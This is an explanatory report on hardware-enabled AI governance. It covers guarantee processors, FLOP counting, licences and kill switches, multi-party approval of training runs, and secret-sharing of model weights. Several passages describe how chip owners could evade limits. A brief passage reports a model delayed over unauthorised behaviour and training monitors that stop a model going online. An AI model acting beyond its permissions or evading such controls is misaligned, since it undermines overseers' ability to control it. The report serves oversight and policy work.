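Companies already sell small security processors in enclosures that respond to tampering. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four such devices held the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips are also harder to enclose, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and staff need to replace parts that fail. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but a single faulty chip might force someone to open it, and one successful intrusion would expose every chip inside.

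A guarantee processor that relied on the AI chip's reports about its own work would be no more trustworthy than the chip. Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" design addresses much of this problem by routing all data and instructions through a component that the guarantee processor can read. The interlock can also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure and give the decryption keys only to approved chips, so it has a reliable record of which chips are working together and can keep others out. Because the AI chip can remain a black box, its manufacturer would have to disclose less, and the same device could be adapted to several kinds of chip.

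The interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which is heaviest close to the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and compare this with the roughly 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations an H100 can perform each second.

| Where the interlock sits | Traffic on an H100 (gigabytes per second) | Encryption work as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 11% |
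| On the fast links to neighbouring chips | 900 | 3% |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, a separate part that data-centre operators can replace, as Amazon does with its own design. But a network card handles only the traffic that passes through it. To check calculations inside the server, it would have to read the AI chip's memory from outside, and they are less confident that those readings would be trustworthy.

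### Counting FLOP across many chips

If each chip reported only its total computation, a company could evade a limit on training runs by presenting one long run as several short, unrelated ones, or by claiming that 80% of its chips were serving customers when all of them were training. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching the count to the data, so that each result carries a record of all the computation that could have contributed to it.

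1. Each chip switches off and on again, which clears any data left in its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its full list of sessions and their counts.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own list. If a session is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

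The compute behind a result is then the sum of the counts on the list:

total FLOP = count for session 1 + count for session 2 + … + count for session n

Listing each chip's FLOP separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With the list, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, so the total is correctly 3,000.

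Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a list covering a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes chips typically exchange during training, but it would be a lot to add to every short message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of a whole group.

The weak point is data from outside the cluster. A company could finish one run, save the result and bring it back as "new" data with a compute count of zero. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the data and sign its hash, or the interlock could accept only data whose hash was recorded a certain time earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the minimum is 27 months plus training time. The delay would also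 apply to a model as large as GPT-6 Astra, which probably took almost that much compute.

Unlike a cap on pretraining, a count that follows the data includes the compute used to generate examples for reinforcement learning. But it may omit attempts that the developer discards, because a chip sends its count only with its result. Reinforcement learning can involve many failed attempts, so the omission could be large.

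The scheme also assumes that the interlock has an accurate count of its own chip's compute, which it cannot get just by monitoring the data going in and out. It could estimate the count from the chip's instructions or power use. The most convenient option is to read the performance counters that Nvidia's chips already have, but these exist to help programmers find slow code, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. Because the readings could reveal secrets about the work, Nvidia also switches the counters off in its full protected mode, which offers the best attestation on current chips.

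A cap on an owner's share of compute would need less than this, because the verifier would have to know only how much each owner's chips had done in total, not which results fed into which. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler meter for this purpose, with each chip measuring its own activity and signing the reading. IFP, an American think tank, compares hardware verification to the odometer, which let people selling used cars prove how far the cars had been driven. A verifier could add up the readings for each owner if it had a complete registry of the chips.

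Petrie and Aarne hope that guarantee processors will eventually check more than quantity, for example whether a workload involves reinforcement learning or whether a developer ran a safety test properly. The developer's software would declare each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample. They estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. With 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte every second, too much for each device to keep a full copy, so the devices would have to divide up the checking. Petrie and Aarne consider this kind of checking the most valuable research goal in their plan, but think it still needs a lot of work.

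### Licences and other ways to refuse

A guarantee processor that can count to 10^26 FLOP can also halt the work at that point. The difference between verifying and halting matters most when someone breaks the rules openly. Between rival states, Aarne and Petrie saw reasons to prefer verification alone, because the victims of a violation could respond at once. People inside a country whose leader is seizing power may have no chips of their own to respond with, so they have more to gain from chips that halt prohibited work.

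An operating licence would give a chip permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. O'Gara and colleagues divide the system into three parts. The licence is a signed file that sets how much work a particular chip may do. A meter in the chip tracks the work, perhaps by counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. A throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, so an owner cannot copy it to other chips or use it twice. Parts of the idea have a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

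The throttle can slow the chip without switching it off completely. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU would run at 1% of its normal speed. Another design, by Petrie, would spread up to 10,000 small locks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. If each lock needed about 40,000 transistors, 10,000 of them would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks the locks would probably have to be larger to resist physical attack.

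A refusal to renew a licence takes effect only when the current licence expires. Petrie and Aarne give three months as an example of a licence's length. In the three months after the last renewal, a leader with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly two-thirds of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. With a one-week licence, the figure would be about 5 × 10^25. However, short licences mean more work for operators, and a fault at the issuer could also stop law-abiding companies. An owner might also save up unused allowance, which Petrie and Aarne suggest countering with usage reports.

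Licences can reach a chip by any route, including on a storage device carried into the building, so the chip does not need an internet connection. A licence can also require the chip to have the latest version of the rules. Without that condition, owners could decline to install a stricter version.

Networking limits restrict how many chips can work together. In the "fixed set" version, chips communicate quickly within an approved group and slowly with everything else. One proposal, which began with a request for comment from the American export-control bureau, BIS, would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100's fast links carry. In the "adjustable cap" version, each chip checks the identity of the others before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the number it may connect to. This makes it easier to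 replace broken chips, which is a problem for a fixed set.

These limits are becoming less effective because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to research that Ansari cites. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

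Networking limits are also poorly suited to preventing concentration, even if they work as intended. They might stop a company from training a very large model, but a company with a thousand approved groups of chips could still run a copy of an existing model on each one. Whether one person could command millions of AI workers depends on the total number of chips, which a limit on group size doesn't change. Operating licences fit the problem better, because an issuer can withhold them from all of one owner's chips.

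Any chip designed to stop working under certain conditions may also stop by mistake. If each chip's enclosure gave a false alarm only once in a hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have about three false alarms a day. These would be a nuisance if each one called an inspector, and expensive if each one destroyed a chip.

### How close are these devices to use?

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means a working system or prototype exists, "near-term" means only engineering remains, "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it. The table gives the ratings for this section's mechanisms.

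| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Use against concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with current commercial chips | Near-term | Shows which software a cooperative owner started |
| Attestation that could withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D | Shows the same for an owner who might tamper |
| FLOP meters on the chip | Requires R&D | Measure each owner's share of compute |
| FlexHEG certificates | Requires R&D | Show the size of a run and how the developer trained the model |
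| Operating licences and off-switches | Requires R&D | Stop the chips of an owner who breaks a limit |
| Networking limits built into chips | Speculative | Restrict large training runs, but not the number of copies |

None of them is in the top category, which includes cloud records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. Ansari based the ratings on published work and did not test any devices, and the outdated statement about GPUs shows that such a survey can lag behind the industry. But the ratings for flexHEGs and licences look sound, because the people designing these mechanisms give similar accounts. IFP's proposal for a three-year, $30 million programme aims only for a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

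Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for the largest data-centre projects, but they expected chipmakers to need one to four years to add the device to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work, so the whole process would last 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. A device added to existing chips could be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to fit.

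*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the related point that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. For a limit on shares, this problem would shrink quickly, as it would with undeclared chips, because new chips would soon make up most of the world's compute. Waiting carries a different risk, which is that by the time the devices are ready, nobody may be able to require them. Ansari warns that hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that China is investing heavily to end that dependence.

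Gloria Z is more hopeful about attestation, because companies that sell private AI services have their own reasons to improve it. Software bugs and incomplete start-up records have known remedies, and open chip designs are slowly reaching commercial products. There is still no settled way to account for all of a data centre's compute, or to establish that the manufacturer that put the keys in the chips can be trusted. Commercial demand may do little to improve the accounting, because a customer who wants a private conversation does not care what the other chips in the building are doing.

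Petrie and Aarne describe a weaker arrangement that might work on chips already in use. New firmware would periodically require a licence, which the issuer would renew only after auditors had received evidence that the owner was following the rules. This would combine attestation with the power to stop the chips, but it would still have the physical weaknesses of current hardware. It would also need the help of the manufacturer, which for most of the world's AI compute is Nvidia, because the chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

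## How could a training run or a release be made to need several parties' consent?

If a chip can block workloads, someone must still decide which ones it blocks. If one regulator or manufacturer holds the only signing key, power over the chips passes from their owner to the key holder and is as concentrated as before. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to divide that power.

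### A start switch with several keys

Under one proposal, AI chips would start a large job, whether a training run or large-scale use of a finished model, only after several parties had signed it. Within one country, the signers might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Each would examine the job before signing, and the chips would check the signatures before carrying out any instructions. Protocols for combining signatures already exist, but chipmakers would have to change their hardware and software to require them.

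Sastry and colleagues compare this to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, locks that need more than one authorised person to open. The locks make accidents and malicious use less likely and accountability clearer, but their main purpose is to stop people from using a weapon without orders from above. They do not restrain an American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A start switch would have the same weakness if all its key holders answered to one chief executive or head of state.

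Nuclear weapons are meant to stay locked, whereas data centres start large jobs all the time. Any delay in getting consent would cost money, and each key holder could exploit that. Sastry and colleagues warn that requiring several parties' consent might spread power by stopping anyone from acting alone, or might concentrate enormous power in every party with a veto. They add that well-meant vetoes have often blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the veto's purpose.

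The key holders would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and some of those details would be trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest carefully limiting what the key holders see, and perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs to confirm facts about a planned run without revealing the rest. Neither would help with abilities that nobody can predict before training starts. Sastry and colleagues call the idea of requiring several parties' consent speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

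A simpler version needs no new chips. Cloud companies could refuse to provide large amounts of compute until a customer met conditions such as submitting an audit of its model. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to set the conditions, because cloud companies make money by granting access. Like audits of cloud providers, these conditions would cover only rented compute.

The start switch would control online services better than the publication of weights. A company that offers a model as an online service has to keep running it, so the key holders could refuse to sign for the chips it runs on. Publishing the weights takes very little computing, and anyone who downloaded them could run the model on older chips that don't require signatures.

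### Signing the rules instead of each run

Examining every large run would take a lot of time, so in the scheme in Aarne and Petrie's appendix, the parties sign the rules that the chips enforce, and any run that follows the rules can go ahead. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, had already suggested firmware that several parties would sign and periodically renew. The goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari's April 2026 survey still rated flexHEGs as needing research.

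Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a chip would accept new rules:

1. The parties agree on an update, and each signs its hash with a secret key.
2. The guarantee processor beside the AI chip computes the hash itself and checks every signature against its list of authorised signers.
3. If there are enough valid signatures, it installs the update. If not, it keeps the old rules.

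The update can be sent over an insecure connection, because any change to it would invalidate the signatures. *Governable AI* (2025) makes this point about a similar scheme that requires signatures from a set number of authorised people.

The simplest arrangement would require every member of a small group of approvers to sign. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states, whose public keys would go into each device during assembly. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. Requiring all approvers to agree makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. It also makes the rules slow to change, and no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

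Unanimity therefore lets the most cautious party decide whether a run starts, but it lets the least cautious party, which could easily be the state in the lead, decide whether a restriction is adopted. The table compares this with two other kinds of signature in Aarne and Petrie's scheme.

| What the parties sign | Signatures needed | Effect if one party refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A large job, in the start switch | All | The job does not start |
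| A change to the chips' rules | All, in the simplest arrangement | The old rules stay until they expire |
| An extension of the old rules | Some of the approvers, such as a majority | None, unless enough others also refuse |
| An operating licence for a chip | Any one of several major states | None, unless all the others also refuse |

The licence arrangement protects chip owners from a hostile government, since a chip would stop only if every state on the list refused to license it. For the same reason, the arrangement would not stop a company backed by one of those states.

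Some limits would also be hard to write as rules, because whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the result, which the chip cannot detect. Aarne and Petrie expect a compromise in which the chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training outright and developers share verified test results for other powerful models.

### Six votes out of nine

The alternative to unanimity is k-of-n approval. Suppose there are nine votes and a new rule needs six. Any six members can then impose a rule on the other three. To block one, opponents have to leave fewer than six votes in favour, which takes four:

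votes needed to block = n − k + 1 = 9 − 6 + 1 = 4

Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few because it is the largest minority that the others can outvote. In this example, n − k is three, and three refusals still leave the six votes needed to pass the rule.

Members could have different numbers of votes. A state with four of the nine votes could block any rule by itself and would need only two more to pass one. Aarne and Petrie think large multinational companies might be influential enough to negotiate their own vote. They also consider letting several independent representatives share a state's votes, but expect governments to make those representatives vote together.

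To illustrate the choice of k, suppose nine key holders vote independently on individual runs, and each approves 95% of harmless runs and 30% of dangerous ones. If all nine must agree, they approve only 63% of the harmless runs and almost none of the dangerous ones. If six are enough, they approve more than 99.9% of the harmless runs, which is much better for the industry, but also about one in 40 of the dangerous ones. Real key holders would see the same evidence and face the same political pressure, so their mistakes would often coincide.

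A supermajority rule is attractive for limiting concentration mainly because the leading state could not block a new restriction alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept this if they were unsure which of them would end up in the lead. However, a majority could write rules to slow down a kind of chip used mainly in one country, or to force a leading state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring the system close to unanimity again.

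Petrie and Aarne note that an update could also replace the process for approving later updates or the list of signers. In the example, six members could approve an update that removed the other three from the list, leaving them without a vote. If approval had to be unanimous, no member could be removed without consenting.

Aarne and Petrie would like to prevent this kind of abuse with rules about future rules. These are difficult to write in terms a chip can check. A chip can count signatures, but it can't reliably detect whether a new rule is unfair to one state.

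### What happens when the rules expire

If updates were optional, owners could ignore the strict ones. Aarne and Petrie would therefore make each update expire, perhaps after one month for the first versions and three months for later ones. A clock in the device would track the time, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a new version by the deadline.

Expiry sets a deadline for resolving any disagreement between approvers. Suppose every approver must sign each update, and one refuses until the others share their best model. If nobody gives way within three months, all the chips in the scheme lock. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls would have even more to gain by refusing, because everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running.

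The main remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the existing rules without the rest. If one signature were enough, no single state could gain leverage over the others by refusing to sign. But a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for some of its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that newer rules existed.

Requiring more signatures makes this kind of cheating harder but extortion easier. If there were three approvers and an extension needed two signatures, a state would need an accomplice to keep the old rules secretly, but any two approvers could refuse to extend them and make demands of the third. In the nine-vote example, an extension would have to require at least four signatures, because with only three, the three members who had lost the vote could extend the old rules and ignore the new ones.

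Chips could also report which version of the rules they are running and refuse to return to an older one. This would expose a data centre still using old rules, but only if its chips reported. A state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret site. It could also delay installing an update until everyone else had installed it, and meanwhile do work that the others' chips no longer allowed.

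Another remedy would prevent approvers from signing two conflicting versions by keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Anyone can check a signature to confirm that an approver signed something, but it is much harder to prove that the approver signed nothing else. They think this would probably need evidence from every device that holds a copy of the key.

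Voting makes conflicting updates harder to pass, even without special hardware. Any two groups of six out of nine share at least three members, so two incompatible updates could both pass only if at least three members signed both. This protection does not cover extensions, which need fewer signatures.

### A minimum that nobody can take away

A chip whose licence or full rules have expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) defines this as a simple and fairly restrictive set of rules. In one version, the chip would run more slowly, but nobody could revoke the permission to use it. In another, a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside could run anything. The baseline could also permanently allow certain approved jobs, such as running models that the authorities had found safe.

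Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, since it would guarantee some computing to everyone and make it impossible to ban small models everywhere. It would also make hostage-taking less effective, because hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models while the approvers argued. States might then be more willing to accept majority voting, but a major state would probably still refuse any arrangement that could shut it out of frontier research indefinitely. The baseline would also be hard to build into early devices.

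A generous baseline would also weaken control over whoever owns the most chips because, like networking limits, it would not restrict how many copies of an existing model they could run. A strict baseline would avoid this problem, but would make expiry more damaging to ordinary users.

The approvers could also accept the veto as useful. Aarne and Petrie suggest that development with possible consequences for all humanity might reasonably require every major party's consent. Research chips could need regular renewal, while chips that serve customers stayed on the baseline. This would restrain a leader who wanted a stronger model, provided the baseline prevented research.

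The last option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners would not have to install updates, so nobody could threaten them by refusing to sign one. The rules would start out very strict, perhaps after a serious AI accident, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. But the approvers could not force owners to fix security flaws in the first version, and they could not add a restriction if one company or state later pulled ahead.

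### How companies decide now

No major developer needs the consent of several independent parties to start a training run. OpenAI makes the decision internally. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and can advise against a release, but the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

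OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has gone online. For research jobs, a central system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This helps against a model that misbehaves or an employee who breaks the rules, but it does not restrain the executives whose orders the system follows.

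In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. Unlike a signature collected beforehand, a check during training can take account of abilities that nobody foresaw at the start. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes this as an aspiration. Its guidelines do not let an outside body reject the argument.

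OpenAI's internal checks can still stop a release. On 28 September the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The delay shows that the leadership will accept a commercial cost for safety, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the leadership itself wanted to misuse a model. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's safety effort looked genuine, but said that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

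Anthropic also sets its own limits. In April 2026 it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. By November it had started waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents such steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Outside evaluators with employee-like access can check whether the company keeps to them, but the company could still drop them.

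California and the European Union have laws on frontier AI, but neither law requires a developer to get anyone's consent before it starts training a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with these laws. It describes risk assessments for models released to the public and, in some cases, models used only by staff.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026, Axios) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Board oversight adds a second decision-maker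 because a board can overrule a chief executive, but only where the directors are independent enough to use that power.

### Government power to block a run

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block, or at least discourage, the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

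OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, in which independent evaluators could not block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the sharpest difference between the two plans. It also warns that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work, including agreed thresholds and qualified assessors, does not exist yet.

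Amodei's November outline goes further by also letting the government block a training run inside a company. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a model it judged too capable for its safeguards, even if there were no immediate danger. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret. Companies would also have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

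This change matters a great deal for concentration because a power to block releases does not prevent exclusive access, where a few executives keep a model for themselves. Combining tests of internal models with a power to block internal training could help prevent it.

But the outline would not cap anyone's share of compute. In September, Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers thresholds based on capability, because they reward a company for making its models safer. A company with good enough safeguards could therefore keep growing, however far ahead it was.

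Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits, published on the same day as the outline, has no waiting period and no enforcer. Parekh treats this as the main difference between the two companies' positions. But OpenAI had said in September that it wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on capability, so it does not reject all government involvement.

Some of the pressure for such measures comes from staff at AI companies. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would make a slowdown possible, but governments and companies would still have to decide who could order one.

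The outline has been received coldly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be shaping regulation to suit itself. The risk is real because a rich company can pay for tests and assessors more easily than a start-up can, and Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that corporations might try to use government control over compute for their own ends. But thresholds based on capability would affect the leading developers first, including Anthropic, so the outline would not simply protect Anthropic from competition.

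A federal law that let officials stop a training run looks unlikely in the near future. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. But the administration prefers light regulation, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. Amodei also wants federal law to leave states free to go further, and he intends his principles for other countries too. If several governments adopted them, a company might need the consent of more than one.

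The table compares the current arrangements with the proposals.

| Arrangement | Does it bind the company's leadership? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviews and halt system | No, although the board can intervene | Partly, where OpenAI gives reviewers access |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Partly, through embedded evaluators |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Partly, through external audits |
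| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | Not without an enforcer | They have not said how |
| Amodei's November outline | Yes, if it becomes law | Yes, through government or licensed testers |
| Rules signed by several states | Yes, on chips that enforce them | Yes, if the states trust the hardware |

Only the last of these would also bind a government. Under Amodei's outline, a company would need the government's permission to train a dangerous model, but a president who controlled the agency could grant it to a favoured company or a national project. Courts and state laws might prevent this, but the chips would not unless some of the keys belonged to people the president could not dismiss.

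## How could control of model weights be divided?

A start switch gives its key holders little control over model weights that someone has already copied. A developer can encrypt the weights, but if one person holds the decryption key, that person controls the model. Since 1979, cryptographers have known how to divide a key among several people so that only a large enough group of them can use it.

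### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method, called secret sharing, uses arithmetic instead. It turns a secret number into n shares, so that any k shares can rebuild the number and k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

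The simplest version works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. The numbers wrap around at 11, as the hours on a clock do at 12, so every result is between 0 and 10.

1. The person splitting the key picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line q(x) = 7 + 5x.
2. The first holder receives q(1) = 12, which wraps around to 1. The second receives q(2) = 17, which becomes 6, and the third receives q(3) = 22, which becomes 0.
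3. The person destroys the original key and the slope.
4. Later, the first two holders combine their shares. The shares differ by 6 − 1 = 5, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from the first share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps around to 7.

The first holder knows only that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. A key of 0 would mean a slope of 1, and a key of 3 would mean a slope of 9. Each possible key fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all eleven keys remain equally likely.

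To require k holders instead of two, the line becomes a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

q(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Real keys are much longer, but the method is the same. Each share is as long as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model directly among nine holders would require each to store a terabyte. It is easier to encrypt the model once and split the 256-bit key, so that each holder stores about 32 bytes.

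A high k protects against betrayal but makes losing a share more dangerous. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three parts to read the result. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It then switched to a 2-of-3 rule, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). An election can be run again, but a lost key could make a model permanently unreadable. If each of nine holders independently had a 1% chance of losing a share in a given year, a rule requiring all nine shares would have about a 9% chance of failing that year. A rule requiring any six would have about a one-in-a-million chance.

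Holders can also replace their shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve through it. A thief who stole one old share cannot combine it with new ones. But the old shares still work with each other, so enough holders have to destroy theirs that too few remain to recover the key.

Secret sharing can also preserve one person's control. In one of Shamir's examples, a company requires three shares to sign a cheque. It gives each vice-president two shares, every other executive one and the president three, so the president can sign alone.

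### Stored weights and weights in use

Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but chips have to read the weights to run the model, so somebody's machines must hold them in usable form while the model is in service. Newer methods let the holders of the key shares decrypt a file together without rebuilding the key in one place, but they still produce a readable file. If the owner of the machines keeps a copy of that file, the shares no longer limit the owner's use of the weights.

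Trusted execution environments reduce this risk by keeping the readable weights in a sealed part of the processor. Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models this way on TPUs. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that such systems do not prevent misuse once a model has left the protected environment. Some researchers have therefore trained models to work properly only on inputs processed with a secret key, which makes a stolen copy less useful. Most of these methods assume that the weights stay fixed after release, but many organisations update their models every week or month.

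Another proposal, model locking, would have AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model on authorised machines, but nobody could run it elsewhere until an oversight body released a key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends combining this with caps on FLOP or with operating licences, because locking can delay a release but cannot stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Locking also would not prevent exclusive access, since an executive could still use the model on the authorised machines.

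People can also misuse a model without access to its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside vendors had used its models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, without permission. Nobody took any weights, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

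### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the fullest published plan for dividing weights between states. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The plan is named after Intelsat, an organisation the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

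Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its models, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. The draft treaty requires permission for training runs above 10^27 FLOP. That is slightly more than the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so the project would have to lower the limit to stop members from training models of that size on their own.

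Forethought proposes an international AGI project but worries that the United States might seize its data centres once they had produced AGI. If technically feasible, the project would prevent this by encrypting the weights and giving each founding country a part, so that decryption would require two-thirds of the founders. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the version posted on a discussion forum, gives Shamir's secret sharing as an example of how to do this. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

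The founders' votes would depend on their investment. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The table shows the consequences of these rules.

| Action | What it takes | Could the US do it alone? | Could the other founders do it without the US? |
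|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the weights | Six founders | No | Yes |
| Block decryption | Four founders refusing | No | Yes |
| Shut down the data centres | One founder with a working switch | Yes | Yes |
| Pass an ordinary decision | A majority of votes | Yes | No |
| Pass a major decision | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | No | No |

Any six of the nine founding countries could decrypt the weights together, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States. The five intelligence partners would need one more country, and the four chip-supply countries could block decryption if they all refused.

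The voting rules therefore give the United States more power than the encryption does. It could veto a release in a vote, but it could not physically stop six other founders from decrypting the weights. Its switch would let it shut down the project's data centres, including those abroad, but those founders could still copy the decrypted weights and run the model on chips outside the project, so the United States would have to trust them to respect the treaty.

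The 52% figure also assumes that every share carries a vote. The other founders would hold 15% between them, and 10% would go to countries that have agreed not to train frontier models. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all of it, and the project counted only shares with votes, the American share would be:

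52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5%

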